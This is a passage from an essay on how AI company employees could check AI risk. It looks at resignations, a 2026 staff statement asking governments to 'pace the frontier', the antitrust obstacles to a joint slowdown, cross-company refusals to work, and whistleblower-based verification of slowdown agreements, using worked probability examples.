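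AI companies could lose their critics in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 50 people who know of a danger each have a 21 per cent chance of reporting it, and the other 40 each have a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, and the chance of at least one report is 94 per cent. If the ten, a fifth of the group, resign in protest over something else, the chance of at least one report falls to 33 per cent.

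Staying has its own risks. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, and could feel that they had heard the other side before going ahead. An AI company can likewise point to its worried researchers as proof that it takes safety seriously. People who stay also keep helping to build the technology they fear, and may find it harder each year to admit that they should have left.

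A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone still faces that danger after resigning, unlike a passenger who can stop using a railway they dislike. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. He let colleagues believe that he was leaving for personal reasons, and the work went on without him. His example suggests that one person's quiet departure achieves very little, though it spared him from doing work he thought wrong.

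A public departure can achieve more, mainly because companies need to recruit. Wiblin argues that companies respond to staff who object or resign loudly because they fear other employees will decide they are working for the "bad guys". A warning from someone who has resigned may also be easier to believe than a complaint from someone still drawing a salary. But if the person leaves the leading company for a rival just behind it, the lead shrinks both because the leader loses a researcher and because the rival gains one.

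Employees can also threaten to leave. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking for a particular change and offering to stay if the company makes it, which gives the company a reason to agree. The threat is strongest when several people make it together and mean it.

An employee who sees the safety tests is probably more useful staying at the company, as long as they are willing to report what they see. The case for leaving is stronger for someone whose work mostly makes models more capable and who rarely learns about their dangers. Coxon worked on training and seems to fit the second description. He also tried speaking out first, by signing a statement that AI staff published six weeks before he resigned.

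### "Pacing the Frontier"

Pacing the Frontier (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow them all. So they asked the US government to support international work on technical and legal means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

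The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures. More of them came from Anthropic than from OpenAI and Google combined.

| Employer | Signatures in the saved copy | Some senior signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
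| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety |
| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research |

The remaining 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist is the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Willison gives a later total of 1,324 names, including Ilya Sutskever's.

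The signatories were a small share of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures that evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The last figure is probably a little too high, because some of the Google signatories worked elsewhere at Google. Mowshowitz points out that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed, and that xAI was conspicuously absent.

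Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signatories (267) stayed anonymous, even though two of the signatories' employers endorsed the statement. Some may have been more worried about abuse from strangers than about displeasing their managers. Others may have thought that an employer that approved in July might not approve later.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Anthropic noted that its chief executive had signed. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Meta was visibly divided. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, its chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg called his rivals' talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

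The endorsements make the statement weaker evidence of staff power, because the employees were asking for something their leaders already said they wanted. In early June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI proposed an international body a few days later that could slow development when needed. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios.

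The request was also modest. The signatories did not ask any company to pause or slow down in July. They proposed no limit on AI, no deadline and no test for deciding when to act, and they didn't promise to do anything themselves if the US government refused. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support.

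That modesty let people with very different opinions sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good if governments did it badly, but he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he wrote, without giving an example, that he had seen how it pressed companies to "cut corners on safety".

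The economist Christian Catalini, one of several critics of the statement, asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had asked for an international effort because they expected this problem. His objection would be stronger if he could show that China would refuse any deal it could verify, but nobody yet knows whether it would.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies' leaders, "They could just stop." They could, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their work. But in the race model, a leading company that stops for long leaves the decision about safety to its rival, so an executive can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. The statement contains no rule that would keep smaller companies out, though The Next Web notes the familiar suspicion that large companies want such rules.

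Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signatories had been too timid. He thought the phrase "to realize AI's potential" implied that AI was basically good and needed only a little extra care. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help against AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with part of this but thought that blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Both may be right, since getting more people to sign a statement usually means weakening what it commits them to.

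The signatures may still have changed what companies expect of one another. Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that each side knows what the others think, and all sides know that this is known. This matters if each company would stop provided the others did, as in *Racing to Ruin*. Suppose a company gets 3 if both it and its rival stop, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it stops alone. If it thinks its rival will stop with probability q, its expected reward is 3q from stopping and 1 + q from racing, so it should stop when q is above 50 per cent. A statement that raised q from 40 to 60 per cent would switch the company's decision from racing to stopping, even with the rewards unchanged.

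Signatures from 4 per cent of staff may not move q that far. Executives' actions are better evidence of whether they would stop. Wiblin reports that Anthropic later circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by proving its case in a single court, and each order would expire after 45 days. It is odd to ask for tools to slow AI and then draft one so hard to use, though governments would keep some other powers, and a company can reasonably fear that a power to halt training would be used badly.

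On 4 September, the lawmakers behind the main state AI safety laws asked for more than the employees had. Their letter called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Unions, refusals and antitrust law

Antitrust law gives companies a reason to hesitate before agreeing to slow down together. Two people told The New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to take a break, according to The Irish Times. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which might include an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

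Companies that fear an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. They can also ask Congress to order the slowdown, because antitrust law generally leaves people free to petition the government. "Pacing the Frontier" took the second route. The fear of antitrust law is therefore a reason to involve the government, but it doesn't justify inaction.

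Some employees hope to bypass their executives. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help staff hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged people who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage".

Astral Codex Ten proposes that employee groups borrow from the labour movement, which they could do without forming an official union. American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, and a company that fired them for it could face a legal complaint. Safety staffing, audits and whistleblower protection could count as working conditions. The risk of human extinction probably wouldn't, because extinction would affect everyone, not just employees.

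The most ambitious version would coordinate employees across companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers wanted to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, and argued that Anthropic would build one first if they refused. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike over the same design. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first. In the race model, this would slow both companies alike, though Meta or a Chinese company could still go ahead.

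The plan has legal weaknesses. The protection does not cover supervisors, and many senior researchers manage other people. Unions have an exemption from antitrust law, but in 1945 the Supreme Court held that a union lost it by joining with employers to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that its example may be borderline legal, particularly if the chief executives quietly approved of it.

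Practical obstacles may matter more. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's office workers as largely detached from organised labour, although AI is giving them a new reason to join unions. Frontier researchers are very hard to replace, so even a dozen of them could have real bargaining power. But a strike could reduce the value of their equity, and they disagree about whether a slowdown is needed. Astral Codex Ten urges them to act soon, because they could lose their leverage as early as 2027 if AI can do their research.

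In 2018, Google's staff tried collective refusal over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel its contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The employees changed what Google did, but they didn't stop Project Maven, because Palantir and other contractors carried on the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and it has since signed another deal with the Pentagon despite an employee's objections. Refusal by one company's staff worked as a moral stand and limited that company for some years, but it had much less effect on whether the military got the technology.

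### Using employees to check an agreement

If companies or governments did agree to slow down, employees could help find out who was cheating. Rotblat, who campaigned for disarmament for decades after leaving the Manhattan Project, proposed a similar idea before modern AI. Under his "societal verification", ordinary citizens would have a legal right and duty to report breaches of a disarmament treaty.

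AI researchers have described several agreements that would need such checks. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a company would pause some of its work when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and its rivals would pause related work until suitable safeguards were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that AI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A company would find it much harder to admit that its own model had failed the test than to agree with that principle.

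*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring companies to get a regulator's permission to train and release the largest models, much as aircraft makers need the FAA's approval for a new aircraft. One of the main enforcement problems it identifies is that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally. The staff using the model would know, even though outsiders might never find out. The proposal therefore includes stronger whistleblower protection, which it treats as less urgent than better tests but necessary before approvals begin.

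Employees would complement physical monitoring. An engineer can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model or serving customers, which inspectors may not be able to work out by counting chips and measuring electricity use. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would suit this kind of check, because anyone who could read the training logs could see whether the company had crossed it.

An agreement could require each company to tell its staff what the limits are and whom to contact. An employee would report a suspicious training run and an inspector with the right access would examine it, so the employee would not need to copy the model or send anyone its design. That would reduce the risk of leaking a dangerous method or a trade secret, but not remove it, since even knowing that a company is training a certain kind of model may help a competitor. Companies would also worry that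 a rival might plant an employee to make trouble.

False alarms can be a serious problem even if each employee rarely raises one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is breaking the agreement this year, and that 50 employees would know. Each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the company if it is cheating, and a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it by mistake or out of malice if it is not. At least one employee would then report a cheating company 92 per cent of the time, but only about half of the reported companies would be cheating.

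Waiting for two independent reports before acting would mean that about 95 per cent of the companies acted against were guilty, but it would catch only 72 per cent of the cheats. Reports from two colleagues who heard the same rumour are not independent, so the real figures would be worse. It would probably be better to let one report trigger a quick, confidential check of the records, and to save public accusations and penalties for breaches that the records confirmed.

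The hardest problem is a country where nobody can safely report. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme through an organisation called Biopreparat, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but Western governments got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. If 30,000 people had each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, there would have been a 95 per cent chance that someone did. Many of the staff presumably did not know what the whole programme was for, and those who did knew they would be punished if they talked.

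An AI agreement that relied on whistleblowers would bind open countries more tightly than closed ones. If 50 people in each country knew of a breach, and each person in the open country had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery there would be 92 per cent. If fear cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1 per cent in the closed country, the chance of discovery would be 5 per cent. The United States could not sensibly accept those terms from China, so the two governments would have to rely mainly on inspections and on monitoring chips and power use, with any whistleblower reports as additional evidence.
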